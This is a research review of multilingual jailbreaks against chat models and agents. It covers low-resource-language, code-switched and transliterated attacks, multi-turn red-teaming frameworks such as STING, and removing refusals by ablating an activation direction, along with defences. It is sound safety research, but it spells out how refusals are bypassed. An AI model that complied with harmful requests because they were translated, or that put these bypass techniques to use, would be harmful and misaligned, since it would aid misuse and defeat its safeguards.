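In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven models from five developers in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They translated prompts with Google Translate, kept only the best translations and labelled all answers by hand.

They first sent 47 translated MultiJail requests as single prompts, and these mostly failed. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, in isiZulu (17.4%) and Kiswahili (13.0%). English had the lowest rate on every model, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). With so few prompts, the test could easily have missed a modest gap.

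Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with a rate of 83.49% in Swahili, which they attribute to Deng and colleagues' 2023 test of ChatGPT. That rate probably comes from the tests with AIM. ChatGPT's average for plain translation into three low-resource languages was 14.92%, and Bengali alone was 28.25%, so the Swahili rate was at most 16.5%. This left less room for improvement than the comparison suggests. The isiZulu rate seems to have fallen further, from 53% on GPT-4 in 2023 to at most 17.4% on any of these models, although the prompts were different.

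The results differed for multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacker spreads a harmful goal over several innocent-looking messages. The two researchers translated 55 of these jailbreaks and replayed them. In a separate test, human testers corrected the opening message and then continued the conversation for up to ten messages.

| Language | Lowest rate, replayed | Highest rate, replayed | Average, replayed | Average, human testers |
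| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 52.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 83.6% (GPT-4o-mini) | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 78.2% (GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3) | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili | 41.8% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 70.9% (GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3) | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 21.8% (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) | 58.2% (GPT-4o-mini) | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 21.8% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 58.2% (Grok-3-mini) | 45.7% | 58.0% |

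(Where the table gives two models, the paper's abstract names one and its conclusion the other.)

On average, the replayed conversations worked best in English, partly because they came from a collection of jailbreaks that had already succeeded in English. Still, models that refused nearly all single requests in Afrikaans complied in most of the Afrikaans conversations. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) cites an automated study with similar results, in which vulnerability rose sharply with the length of the conversation and single-turn English tests substantially underestimated it.

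Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower jailbreak success rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu to poor translation, not to better safety training. Consistent with this, models gave more irrelevant and nonsensical answers in those languages. Their other evidence is weaker. They report a correlation of about 0.9 between translation quality and success, but its size suggests they calculated it from language averages, in which case it rests on only a few data points. They also note that human testers raised the success rate by about 12 points in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu, but the rate rose by 15 points in English too, where there was nothing to translate.

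Much of the increase may come from people adapting to the model's replies, which a replayed script can't do. The testers' skill clearly mattered, as success in isiZulu ranged from 29% to 79% depending on the tester. The choice of models may also have raised the human testers' success rate. The replayed averages appear to cover all seven models, while the human testers attacked only three, which didn't include Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant. Poor translation probably limits these attacks, but the study doesn't show by how much.

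### Mixed languages and changed scripts

Attackers can also mix languages. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, had GPT-4o combine the MultiJail translations into single prompts containing about eight languages each. The attack success rates were:

| Model | English | Korean | Javanese | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.4% | 16.6% | 19.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 19.4% | 21.0% | 26.0% |
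| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 13.4% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 22.5% | 28.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5% | 30.2% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 27.4% | 37.2% | 43.2% |

Mixing languages produced roughly double the English rate or slightly more, and on five of the six models the rate was higher than for any individual language in the table. Claude 3 Sonnet was the exception. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained it on these requests, most of which come from a dataset the company published.

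The English column also shows why absolute rates from different studies don't compare well. Deng and colleagues measured a rate under 1% for GPT-4 on the same 315 English requests, while the rate for GPT-4o here is nearly 14%. The studies differ in their instructions to the judge as well as in the model tested.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested an attack that leaves a request in English and translates only the words that make it harmful. The tests covered three small open models and 18 languages. With Yoruba words, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 62% on Aya Expanse 8B. With Zulu words, the rates were 85% and 62%. Success depended less on a language's resource level than it did when the whole request was translated.

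Transliteration had larger effects, which depended mostly on script. Hindi requests succeeded 15% of the time on Llama in their usual script, but 99% of the time in Latin letters. For Korean on Aya, the rate rose from 14% to 98%. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, so such requests are realistic.

These numbers are probably too high, because Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success. They filtered out garbled text, but a fluent answer to a misunderstood question would still have counted. Some results are also hard to explain. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so conversion should have changed little, yet success on Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 75% to zero. On the same model, attacks in romanised Russian succeeded far less often than attacks in English, which doesn't fit the pattern for other non-Latin scripts. The jump for Hindi and Korean is large enough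 to take seriously, but the rates may differ for large commercial models.

### How general the pattern is

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies selected from about 1,500 search results, found a persistent safety gap between high- and low-resource languages. Among the supporting studies, one found that safety declined steadily across twelve Indic languages as language resources decreased, and another found that small changes to the wording of prompts worked much more often in Polish than in English. For attacks that mix languages, the review cites success rates of 67% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4.

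So the gap appears in more than one test set and more than one group of languages, but its present size is much less certain. Lemofouet and colleagues summarise findings without pooling the rates, and they list results from 2023 beside recent ones. They repeat the 79% figure for GPT-4 without mentioning that it combines four languages. They also cite Atil and colleagues as finding low-resource languages more vulnerable to both crafted jailbreaks. That is true of Sonnet 4, but it is the opposite of the paper's headline finding. Most test sets are translated from English and miss locally specific harms, and African languages have few test sets of any kind.

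The pattern varies among newer commercial models, and Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that some are least safe in English. Low-resource languages are a reasonable place to look for weaknesses, but finding a model's worst language requires testing.

### From harmful text to harmful actions

All these experiments measure what a model writes. An automated judge or a person decides whether the answer is harmful, and vague instructions in Zulu can be enough to count. An agent does damage only if it picks the right tools and fills in the right details, so weak language skills could make it fail at a task that a chat model could describe well enough to be counted as harmful. Agents might also comply with more harmful requests than chat models do, since *AgentHarm* found that leading models carried out many harmful tasks without any jailbreak. The results are most relevant to misuse requests, because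 the user asks for something harmful in both settings, but the rates can't be applied to agents.

These studies are much less informative about indirect prompt injection, because the attacker in each was the user and wrote all the human turns. None tested an instruction planted in an email or web page for a model working for someone else. The institutes' ten-language exercise did include prompt injections, but only direct ones.

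Jailbreak requests also differ in kind from injected instructions. Instructions for making a bomb are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to refuse by recognising the subject. "Forward these documents to this address" is an ordinary office request if the user writes it, and is dangerous only when it comes from someone the model shouldn't obey. A model could therefore refuse every AdvBench request in Telugu and still follow instructions in a stranger's Telugu email.

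## Why languages with little training data might be weaker points

The idea that attacks work best in low-resource languages rests on three premises:

1. The model understands the language well enough to follow an instruction in it.
2. Its safeguards are weaker there. Against harmful requests, the safeguard is a learned refusal. Against injected instructions, it is the habit of ignoring commands found in data.
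3. The model can still carry out the task.

If all three hold, attacks should succeed more often in that language than in English. But a shortage of training data affects all three. It weakens the safeguards, which helps the attacker, and it also makes the model worse at understanding requests and acting on them, which doesn't. Roughly,

attack success = share understood × share of those not refused × share of those carried out.

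With invented numbers:

| Training data in the language | Understood | Not refused | Carried out | Attack succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plenty | 99% | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| Some | 85% | 50% | 75% | 32% |
| Very little | 30% | 90% | 25% | 7% |

Refusals are weakest in the language with the least training data, but the attacker does best in the language with a middling amount. This happens only if refusals weaken before understanding does as data gets scarcer. If the model is competent in every language, risk rises as data gets scarcer, and if refusals last as long as understanding does, risk is highest in English.

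### Understanding the request and doing the work

In 2023 tests of GPT-4, an attack's success depended heavily on whether the model understood the request. If unclear answers are left out of Yong and colleagues' counts, GPT-4 complied with 86% of requests in Hmong, 76% in Zulu and 49% in Scottish Gaelic. Its refusals were weakest in Hmong by that measure, but so many of its Hmong answers were unclear that an attack in Zulu was nearly twice as likely to succeed. GPT-4 misunderstood some requests in basic ways. It took the "script" in a request for a hacking script to be a theatre play, and when a request involved releasing a virus, it sometimes only explained what a virus is.

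Translation errors don't always protect the model. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers rose slightly, from 10.19% to 11.15%. Marx and Dunaiski reached the opposite conclusion and consider translation quality the critical factor in their African-language conversations. Conversation length may explain the difference, since a rough translation may be good enough for a single question, but errors accumulate over ten messages.

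An attacker can also avoid the comprehension problem by writing the request in English and asking for the answer in another language. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), which studies attackers who fine-tune a model to make it comply, found this attack stronger overall than translating the whole request into a low-resource language.

A translated request that gets an answer may not get a useful one. Yong and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's answers to the English AIM jailbreak were more detailed than its answers to translated requests, and they suspected that it writes better in English. Jailbreaks that don't use translation can also produce worse answers. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, and that many automated judges overstate their success as a result. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this loss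 on problems with checkable answers. One jailbreak cut accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, while others barely reduced it, and more capable models were no less affected.

*Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) comes close to testing competence separately from refusals. Models tend to refuse less in low-resource languages, which the paper calls the "harmfulness curse", and to give vaguer and less complete answers, which it calls the "relevance curse". The attack it studied is designed to keep the model from properly considering whether to refuse, so weaker refusals can add little to the attack's success. To count as a success, an answer also had to be specific and actionable. The attack worked less well in Hindi and Arabic than in English, as one would expect from the relevance curse.

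The model's language skills were only part of the reason for lower success outside English. On prompts about financial abuse, the stronger model often ignored the instruction to use another language and replied in English (78–89% of the time for Spanish and Arabic). The request for another language seemed to act as an extra trigger for refusal, which also lowered success.

### Why refusals might be weaker

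The simplest explanation is that safety training contains little text in most languages. Developers train models to refuse partly with preference data, which records the better of two answers. Dan and colleagues report that this data is still concentrated in a small set of high-resource languages. Research on attacks has the same bias. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) sampled 80 papers on the security of language technology and found English in 97% of them. Developers could still train on languages that few researchers have tested.

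A lack of safety examples matters because refusals seem to generalise less well than other skills. Yong and colleagues attribute their results to "mismatched generalisation", in which a model's abilities extend to a language but its safety training doesn't. General training on huge amounts of text includes some Zulu, which the model can connect with concepts it learned from English. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples, so the model may learn to refuse requests that resemble those examples but not the same requests in Zulu. Yong and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment shows how to get past GPT-4's safeguards but not why the method works.

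Researchers disagree about which stage of training causes the weakness. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues cites Shen and colleagues (2024), who tie the failures to uneven coverage in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from general text. The review also describes two newer methods that reduce the problem without adding more text in the language. Liang and colleagues (2026) edited a small subset of a model's weights so that harmful requests in low-resource languages produced internal activity more like that of the equivalent requests in high-resource languages. Shin and Hwang (2026) transplanted layers from a model with good safety training into one specialised in a low-resource language. Both report safer answers with little or no loss of general ability. The edited models must already have had enough ability in the language for refusals to work in it, so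 at least part of the problem arises after pretraining.

Improving a model's language skills can make it less safe. Dan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning a model on a low-resource language weakened its refusals, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. In the invented example above, this kind of training would move a language from the bottom row towards the middle one.

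Tokenisation may also contribute. A tokeniser splits text into tokens, and developers build it from the text they have, so common English words tend to stay whole. A Telugu word may become many fragments, each of which also appears in unrelated words. A model might then fail to connect the fragments with the harmful concept that would have triggered a refusal in English. Dan and colleagues note that such tokenisers handle unusual spellings and mixed scripts poorly, so some developers of toxicity filters work with characters or bytes instead. But fragments also make text harder for the model to understand, so a bad tokeniser doesn't necessarily help the attacker.

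Compliance rates from small open models fit none of these explanations neatly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, sent three models 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. These are the shares they complied with in seven of them:

| Model | English | Russian | Arabic | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
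| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 21.0% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Yoruba has by far the least training data of the seven languages and did much worse than the rest. But Japanese and Korean did worse than Thai on all three models, although far more text exists in them. Script can't be the main cause either, because Yoruba uses Latin letters, though its accents may still make the tokeniser split words into more pieces. Isolating the tokeniser's effect would require training models that differ only in their tokenisers.

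### A refusal mechanism that languages share

One might conclude that a model which complies in Yoruba has no ability to refuse in Yoruba. Experiments on models' internal activity suggest otherwise.

At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Wang and colleagues averaged these over 128 harmful prompts and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

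r = average activation (harmful) − average activation (harmless)

This is the refusal direction. The more strongly a prompt's activations point along r, the more likely the model is to refuse. Researchers can test whether r really controls refusals by changing the activations x as the model runs. To remove refusals, they subtract the part of x that lies along r (r̂ is r scaled to length 1):

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

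To strengthen refusals, they add a multiple of r instead.

Wang and colleagues calculated the refusal direction r from English prompts only and removed it while the models processed prompts in other languages. Compliance rose in every language, even in Yoruba, where Gemma's rate was already 57% and rose to 87%. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. Adding the English direction cut Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The models therefore seem to have one refusal mechanism that works in many languages, though Wang and colleagues warn that this may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

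Wang and colleagues think models comply so often outside English because the refusal mechanism doesn't get a clear enough signal. Harmful and harmless prompts produce two well-separated clusters of activations in English, but the clusters are closer together in other languages. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated clusters and around 0 for overlapping ones. On Llama, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. But it was 0.32 in Yoruba, higher than in German, even though Llama complied with 83% of the Yoruba prompts and under 4% of the German ones. This measure of separation therefore can't by itself explain the result in Yoruba, the worst case.

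Ifebi and colleagues found two different failures. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only the models' activations. They scored the probes by the chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 50% is guessing. In high- and mid-resource languages, including Swahili, the probes scored at least 85% from the early layers onward. Yet Qwen and Aya failed to refuse 95–96% of harmful Swahili requests. The models apparently represented the harm, but too weakly along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' scores fell almost to 50% in the later layers, so the models seem to have lost the information that a prompt was harmful.

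Swahili fits the original argument well because the model understands the language but its safeguard still fails. Yoruba fits less well because refusals seem to fail there due to the model understanding too little. However, a probe can find information that the model never uses, so a good probe score in Swahili doesn't prove that the model recognised a request as harmful.

Both failures limit what a defence can do by strengthening refusals. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) sets a minimum, α, for how far activations must point along an English refusal direction v̂:

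h′ = h + max(0, α − h · v̂) v̂

The method leaves the activations h unchanged if they already reach the minimum, and otherwise adds just enough to reach it. The paper reports that this makes refusal words more likely across languages, including Yoruba. But harmless prompts start further below the minimum, so the method pushes them harder towards refusal. The paper therefore treats refusing 10% of harmless prompts as the acceptable limit. Pushing along the direction can't make up for a model's failure to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

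In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) trained a defence using an English refusal direction and then tested it in other languages. They calculated the direction from 15 harmful prompts and ten English refusals. The defence is meant to stop attacks developed on one model from working on another. It adds a small set of trained weights to a model. Training pushes the model's activations on harmful prompts away from those of a second, frozen model and towards the refusal direction, while keeping its behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the original.

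For the language test, they translated 100 hand-written harmful requests into Spanish and Chinese and classified all 1,200 answers by hand. These are the attack success rates before and after adding the defence:

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 3% | 5% → 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% → 0% | 12% → 2% | 5% → 2% |

Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that the English refusal direction generalises across languages. The Spanish result on Mistral is good evidence for this, because the drop from 12 successful attacks to 2 is too large to put down to chance. The other results provide little evidence either way. Llama had few failures to remove, and its Chinese rate rose by a single answer. On Mistral, the defence removed all successful attacks in English, 83% in Spanish and 60% in Chinese, which gives transfer gaps of 17 and 40 percentage points,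 but the Chinese figure is based on only five successful attacks. AnchorRep also trains for several goals at once, so the refusal direction may not account for the whole improvement.

Spanish and Chinese are among the languages with the most training data after English, so testing in them provides no evidence about Yoruba, where the refusal direction had the least effect in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The *AnchorRep* paper is also inconsistent, since its checklist of limitations still describes performance on non-English prompts as untested.

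### Whether risk peaks at middling competence

In some results, attack success roughly rises and then falls as the model's grasp of the language gets weaker. In Yong and colleagues' test, success rates were below 14% in every high- and mid-resource language, highest in Zulu, and lower in Hmong and Guarani, where GPT-4 often misunderstood. But the study put all four low-resource languages in one category, so the only evidence that GPT-4 was worse at Hmong than at Zulu is its unclear answers. Unclear answers also can't count as successes, so if two thirds of the answers are unclear, the success rate can be at most one third.

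Ifebi and colleagues' results for fully translated requests suggest that, on some models, attacks succeed less often in languages with very little data. On Qwen, the attack success rate was 96% in Swahili but averaged about 55% across the five languages with the least data. On Aya, the figures were 95% and about 35%. On Llama, the rate was still 97–100% in Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic.

Reading this as a peak has three problems. Swahili is an outlier even among languages with similar resources, since Llama's rate in Hindi was only 15%. Aya's figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the model reached 95% compliance in the lowest group. And Ifebi and colleagues count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, so a useless answer in Guarani should count as much as a useful one, and a model's inability to do the work can't explain the lower rates. The models must have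 given more answers that the judge classed as refusals, perhaps including some where the model didn't understand the text and merely replied that it couldn't help.

In Wang and colleagues' data the rate is highest in Yoruba, which has the least data, so there is no peak. A peak is still possible, because their 14 languages may not include any that the models understand badly enough for the rate to fall. A convincing test would use harmless tasks to measure each model's competence in each language separately, and would count an attack as successful only if the answer was useful, but none of these studies does both.

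If a peak exists, its position depends on the model. One model may barely understand a language that its successor understands well enough to be dangerous. This isn't inevitable, because safety training can improve at the same time, as it seems to have done between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### Whether the argument applies to prompt injection

The refusal explanation applies directly to misuse requests, but weaker refusals may not be enough for an attack on an agent to succeed. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) found that jailbreaks of agents were not consistently more successful in other languages, including Urdu and Telugu.

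This explanation may not apply to prompt injection. Researchers find the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, but an injected instruction can have harmless wording. To resist it, a model has to recognise that it came from someone with no authority to give it, and none of the experiments on refusal directions described here tested that ability.

Resistance to prompt injection may or may not carry over to languages with little training data. The same markers surround a tool result whatever language it is in, so a model could learn to ignore every command between them, including those in languages missing from its safety training. In that case, resistance to injection would carry over better than refusals do. But if nearly all the training examples contain English commands, the model might learn to ignore only English ones. Ye and colleagues' experiments on role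 confusion make this plausible, since their models relied partly on a text's style to judge who had written it.

An injection may also require less skill in the language than a jailbreak. The model has to understand one sentence, pick a tool that probably has an English name and copy an address that is the same in every language, but it doesn't have to write any Telugu. If risk does peak at middling competence, it should therefore peak at a lower level for simple injections than for jailbreaks that ask for pages of instructions. More complicated injections would lose this advantage if the agent made planning errors.

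Refusals still help against injected instructions that are harmful in themselves, such as an instruction to send threats to everyone in the user's address book. A model that refuses to write threats in English but not in Yoruba would be easier to attack in Yoruba, even if it were equally bad at recognising injected instructions in both languages.

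## Harmful requests made to agents in other languages

Harmful requests to chat models have often worked better in languages with little training data. An agent also has to call the right tools to carry out a request, and in STING, one of the most detailed tests of agents, harmful requests did not consistently work better in those languages (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, *Helpful to a Fault*, 2026). In MAPS, another test, agents' security did get worse outside English.

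### How STING works

STING simulates a user who keeps trying to get an agent to do something harmful. Language models play four roles:

- The strategist turns a harmful goal into a plan, which consists of an innocent-looking persona and a series of steps. If the goal is to post a faked video of a politician, the steps might be to make an image, animate it and post it.
- The attacker plays the persona and writes the messages to the agent.
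- One judge decides whether the agent refused.
- If it didn't refuse, another judge decides whether it completed the current step.

The attacker used the judges' feedback to rephrase its message or move on to the next step. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the plans, and Qwen3-Next filled the other three roles. Qwen3-Next was also one of the agents tested.

Talokar and colleagues tested Qwen3-Next, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. The goals were 44 behaviours from AgentHarm, each worded in four ways, with more or less detail and with or without the names of the tools, which made 176 prompts. For each prompt, STING tried up to ten plans of up to ten turns each and stopped at the first success. The strategist wrote its plans in English, and the attacker carried them out in the language under test but kept exact names, file paths and addresses unchanged.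 Talokar and colleagues also adapted AgentHarm's tools and scoring rules to work in the other languages.

### Two measures and a hazard ratio

The attack success rate is the share of the 176 prompts for which the judges found that at least one plan reached its final step. The AgentHarm score uses fixed checks on what the agent did, such as whether it called the right tools in the right order with suitable arguments. It gives partial credit, and STING records the best score from all the plans it tried.

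The two measures usually rise and fall together, but an agent that answers from memory without calling a tool may satisfy the judges and fail the checks. An agent that calls the right tools but gets useless results may pass the checks and fail to satisfy the judges.

Spreading a task over several turns made agents do more harm. On English prompts, switching from a single message to STING, a multi-turn method, raised the AgentHarm score from 35% to 73% for Qwen3-Next, from 24% to 34% for GPT-5.1 and from 46% to 51% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the increase may come from keeping the best of ten attempts. But extra attempts alone aren't enough to raise the score, since a multi-turn method designed for chatbots did worse than single messages even with five plans.

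Neither measure shows how quickly an attacker succeeds. For this, Talokar and colleagues use survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event such as a relapse. Here the event is the first successful plan, and time is the number of plans tried. The hazard is the chance that the next plan works, given that all the earlier ones failed:

h(s) = P(plan s succeeds | plans 1 to s − 1 failed)

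The hazard ratio compares this chance in another language with the chance in English for the same goal:

h(s) in language L = h(s) in English × hazard ratio of L

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means each new plan is twice as likely to work. The method gives each goal its own baseline, so a few very easy or very hard goals don't distort the comparison. It assumes the ratio is the same for the first plan as for the tenth.

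For Gemini 3 Flash in Urdu, the 95% interval for the hazard ratio is 1.18 to 2.08. This means that the next plan is 18% to 108% more likely to succeed in Urdu than in English, regardless of how many plans have already failed.

A hazard ratio can show differences between languages that are hard to see in the final success rate. Suppose each plan has a 20% chance of working in English and a 30% chance in another language. After ten plans, the attacker has succeeded 89% of the time in English and 97% in the other language, so the two languages look almost equally unsafe.

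### Results by model

The table gives attack success rates (ASR) and 95% intervals for the hazard ratios (HR). Intervals in bold exclude 1.

| Language | Qwen3-Next: ASR | HR | GPT-5.1: ASR | HR | Gemini 3 Flash: ASR | HR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 85.2% | | 44.3% | | 59.7% | |
| Chinese | 85.2% | 0.76–1.20 | 46.6% | 0.73–1.38 | 60.2% | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 89.2% | 0.95–1.44 | 50.6% | 0.84–1.53 | 64.2% | **1.04–1.64** |
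| Ukrainian | 84.7% | 0.73–1.16 | 50.6% | 0.83–1.65 | 65.9% | **1.11–1.79** |
| Hindi | 83.0% | **0.62–0.98** | 52.8% | 0.98–1.95 | 65.3% | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 88.6% | 0.80–1.35 | 46.6% | 0.79–1.47 | 68.8% | **1.18–2.08** |
| Telugu | 80.1% | **0.44–0.74** | 49.4% | 0.87–1.69 | 61.4% | 0.72–1.37 |

Models were not consistently easier to attack in languages with less training data. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to attack in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, but showed no clear difference in Telugu. Qwen3-Next was harder to attack in Hindi and Telugu than in English. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language.

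With 18 comparisons, about one interval should exclude 1 by chance. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that only Telugu on Qwen3-Next and, narrowly, Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The 176 prompts also cover only 44 goals, so they provide less evidence than 176 independent prompts would.

The intervals are also wide, so the study may have missed real differences between languages. On GPT-5.1, the interval for Hindi runs from 0.98 to 1.95, so the true hazard could be nearly double the English one. English had the lowest attack success rate on both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. It may therefore be slightly safer than other languages on these models, even though the languages with the least data don't have the highest attack success rates.

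The AgentHarm scores support the conclusion less clearly. According to the paper's main text, Urdu or Telugu was among the two highest-scoring languages on only one of the three models, but the scores in its appendix put one of them in the top two on all three. Most of the leads are small compared with the margins of error (about 4 to 6 points either way in English), so neither ranking means much.

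Qwen3-Next's lower attack success rate in Hindi and Telugu seems to come from imperfect tool calls. In the transcripts, these often left the attacker's goal unfulfilled. The model doesn't seem to have refused more often, since its AgentHarm scores in those languages (78% and 74%) were slightly higher than in English (73%).

### Checks on other explanations

If agents were more willing to do harm in Telugu but less able to use tools, the two effects could cancel out. Talokar and colleagues used AgentHarm's harmless tasks to test whether ability varied by language. Scores ranged across languages from 74% to 79% for Qwen3-Next, 70% to 78% for GPT-5.1 and 73% to 76% for Gemini 3 Flash. In Telugu, all three models scored within about 3 points of their English results.

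This makes a large loss of ability unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because the check used single messages and the AgentHarm score, which also had not reflected Qwen3-Next's trouble with harmful tasks in Telugu.

Mistakes by the judges are another possible explanation. People checked samples from all seven languages. In the 570 items checked for refusals, 98% of the refusals that the first judge reported were real, and it found 93% of all refusals. In the 260 items checked for completed steps, the figures were 99% and 94%. The published figures pool the languages, so lower accuracy in one language could go unnoticed.

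The English plans might have favoured English attacks, so the strategist also wrote plans in French, Hindi and Telugu for attacks on Qwen3-Next and Gemini 3 Flash. The AgentHarm scores stayed within 2.2 points of those with English plans. The quality of the plans mattered far more than their language. Downgrading the attacker and the judges made little difference, but also replacing the strategist with a weaker model left Qwen3-Next's average score about 11 points below the original.

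Attacks can differ between languages even when they follow the same plan. In an automated comparison, the Telugu messages were the least similar in meaning to the English ones, scoring 0.51, while the other languages scored 0.66 to 0.75. The attacker may have written weaker messages in Telugu, or the comparison model may be less accurate in Telugu. The harmful goals also came from an English test set, which leaves out crimes specific to particular places.

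### An attacker who switches languages

An appendix considers an attacker who can use any of the seven languages, and counts a prompt as broken if the attack worked in at least one:

| Model | English | Best single language | Any of the seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next | 85.2% | 89.2% (French) | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.3% | 52.8% (Hindi) | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.7% | 68.8% (Urdu) | 81.8% |

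So switching languages might help an attacker a great deal, even if no language is much weaker than the rest. But an attacker who can switch also gets up to 70 attempts at each prompt, while one limited to English gets ten. The attacker model's wording is partly random, so more attempts in English would probably have succeeded on more prompts too. The paper describes no such control, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from language.

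A prompt's outcomes in different languages were far from independent. If they had been independent, about 99% of prompts would have succeeded against GPT-5.1 in at least one language, but almost a quarter failed in every language. In Yong and colleagues' 2023 test of GPT-4, attempts in different languages were much closer to independent. For STING's agents, whether a prompt succeeds seems to depend more on its goal than on its language.

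### Using tools in other languages

Studies of harmless tasks show that agents can lose more ability outside English than STING's check suggests. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes a common failure in which an agent understands the request and picks the right tool, but fills in a value in the user's language when the tool accepts only English, so the call fails. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) calls this "argument language mismatch". This mismatch could stop harmful tasks as well as harmless ones.

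STING's adapted tools probably remove much of this obstacle. That makes STING a better test of whether agents are willing to carry out harmful requests, but attacks may fail more often in products whose tools accept only English than in STING.

Translating the tool descriptions doesn't necessarily help. *SEATauBench* (2026) adapts agent tests to Southeast Asian languages. Average task success fell from 68% with all the descriptions in English to 55% with them in a mixture of five languages. Most of the drop came from adding the second language.

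*Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) reports that training a small Qwen model on many languages improved its choice of tools for non-English requests much more than training it on English alone. A developer who trains an agent this way to serve customers better might unintentionally make it more useful to attackers who write in those languages.

Agents may also take different steps when the language changes. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, compared the sequences of tool calls that models chose for the same harmless tasks in 41 languages. They divided the agreement between two languages by the agreement between two runs in the same language. With random variation switched off, four large models scored 71–73%, although correcting for chance agreement cuts these scores to roughly a fifth. The models often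 began by translating the task into English, which may help explain why STING's agents were about equally capable in every language. Because the steps can differ between languages, a safeguard designed around the steps an agent takes in English may not recognise the same task in Hindi. The tool calls were never executed, so the study doesn't show whether the different sequences worked.

### Refusing at the start and finishing the task

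The international network of AI safety institutes tested agents in multiple languages in July 2025, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two unnamed agents in nine languages. Each language had 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, of which 93 were openly harmful requests. Only an outright refusal counted as a pass on these, so an agent that started a harmful task but failed to finish it did not pass.

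Several of the national teams published separate results for the harmful requests:

| Refused outright | Model A (larger, closed) | Model B (smaller, open) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 49% | 33% |
| Japanese | 44% | 27% |
| Hindi | 41% | 31% |
| Kiswahili | 33% | 13% |

Model A refused less often in French than in English, while Model B refused more often. Across all kinds of task, Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern between languages. For harmful requests, the agents in the table were safest in English and clearly less safe in Kiswahili. But each rate has a margin of error of up to 10 points, the agents ran each task once, and different people did the labelling for each language.

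The Canadian team, which tested Farsi, noticed that agents often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi. The team attributed this to weaker tool use and expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improve.

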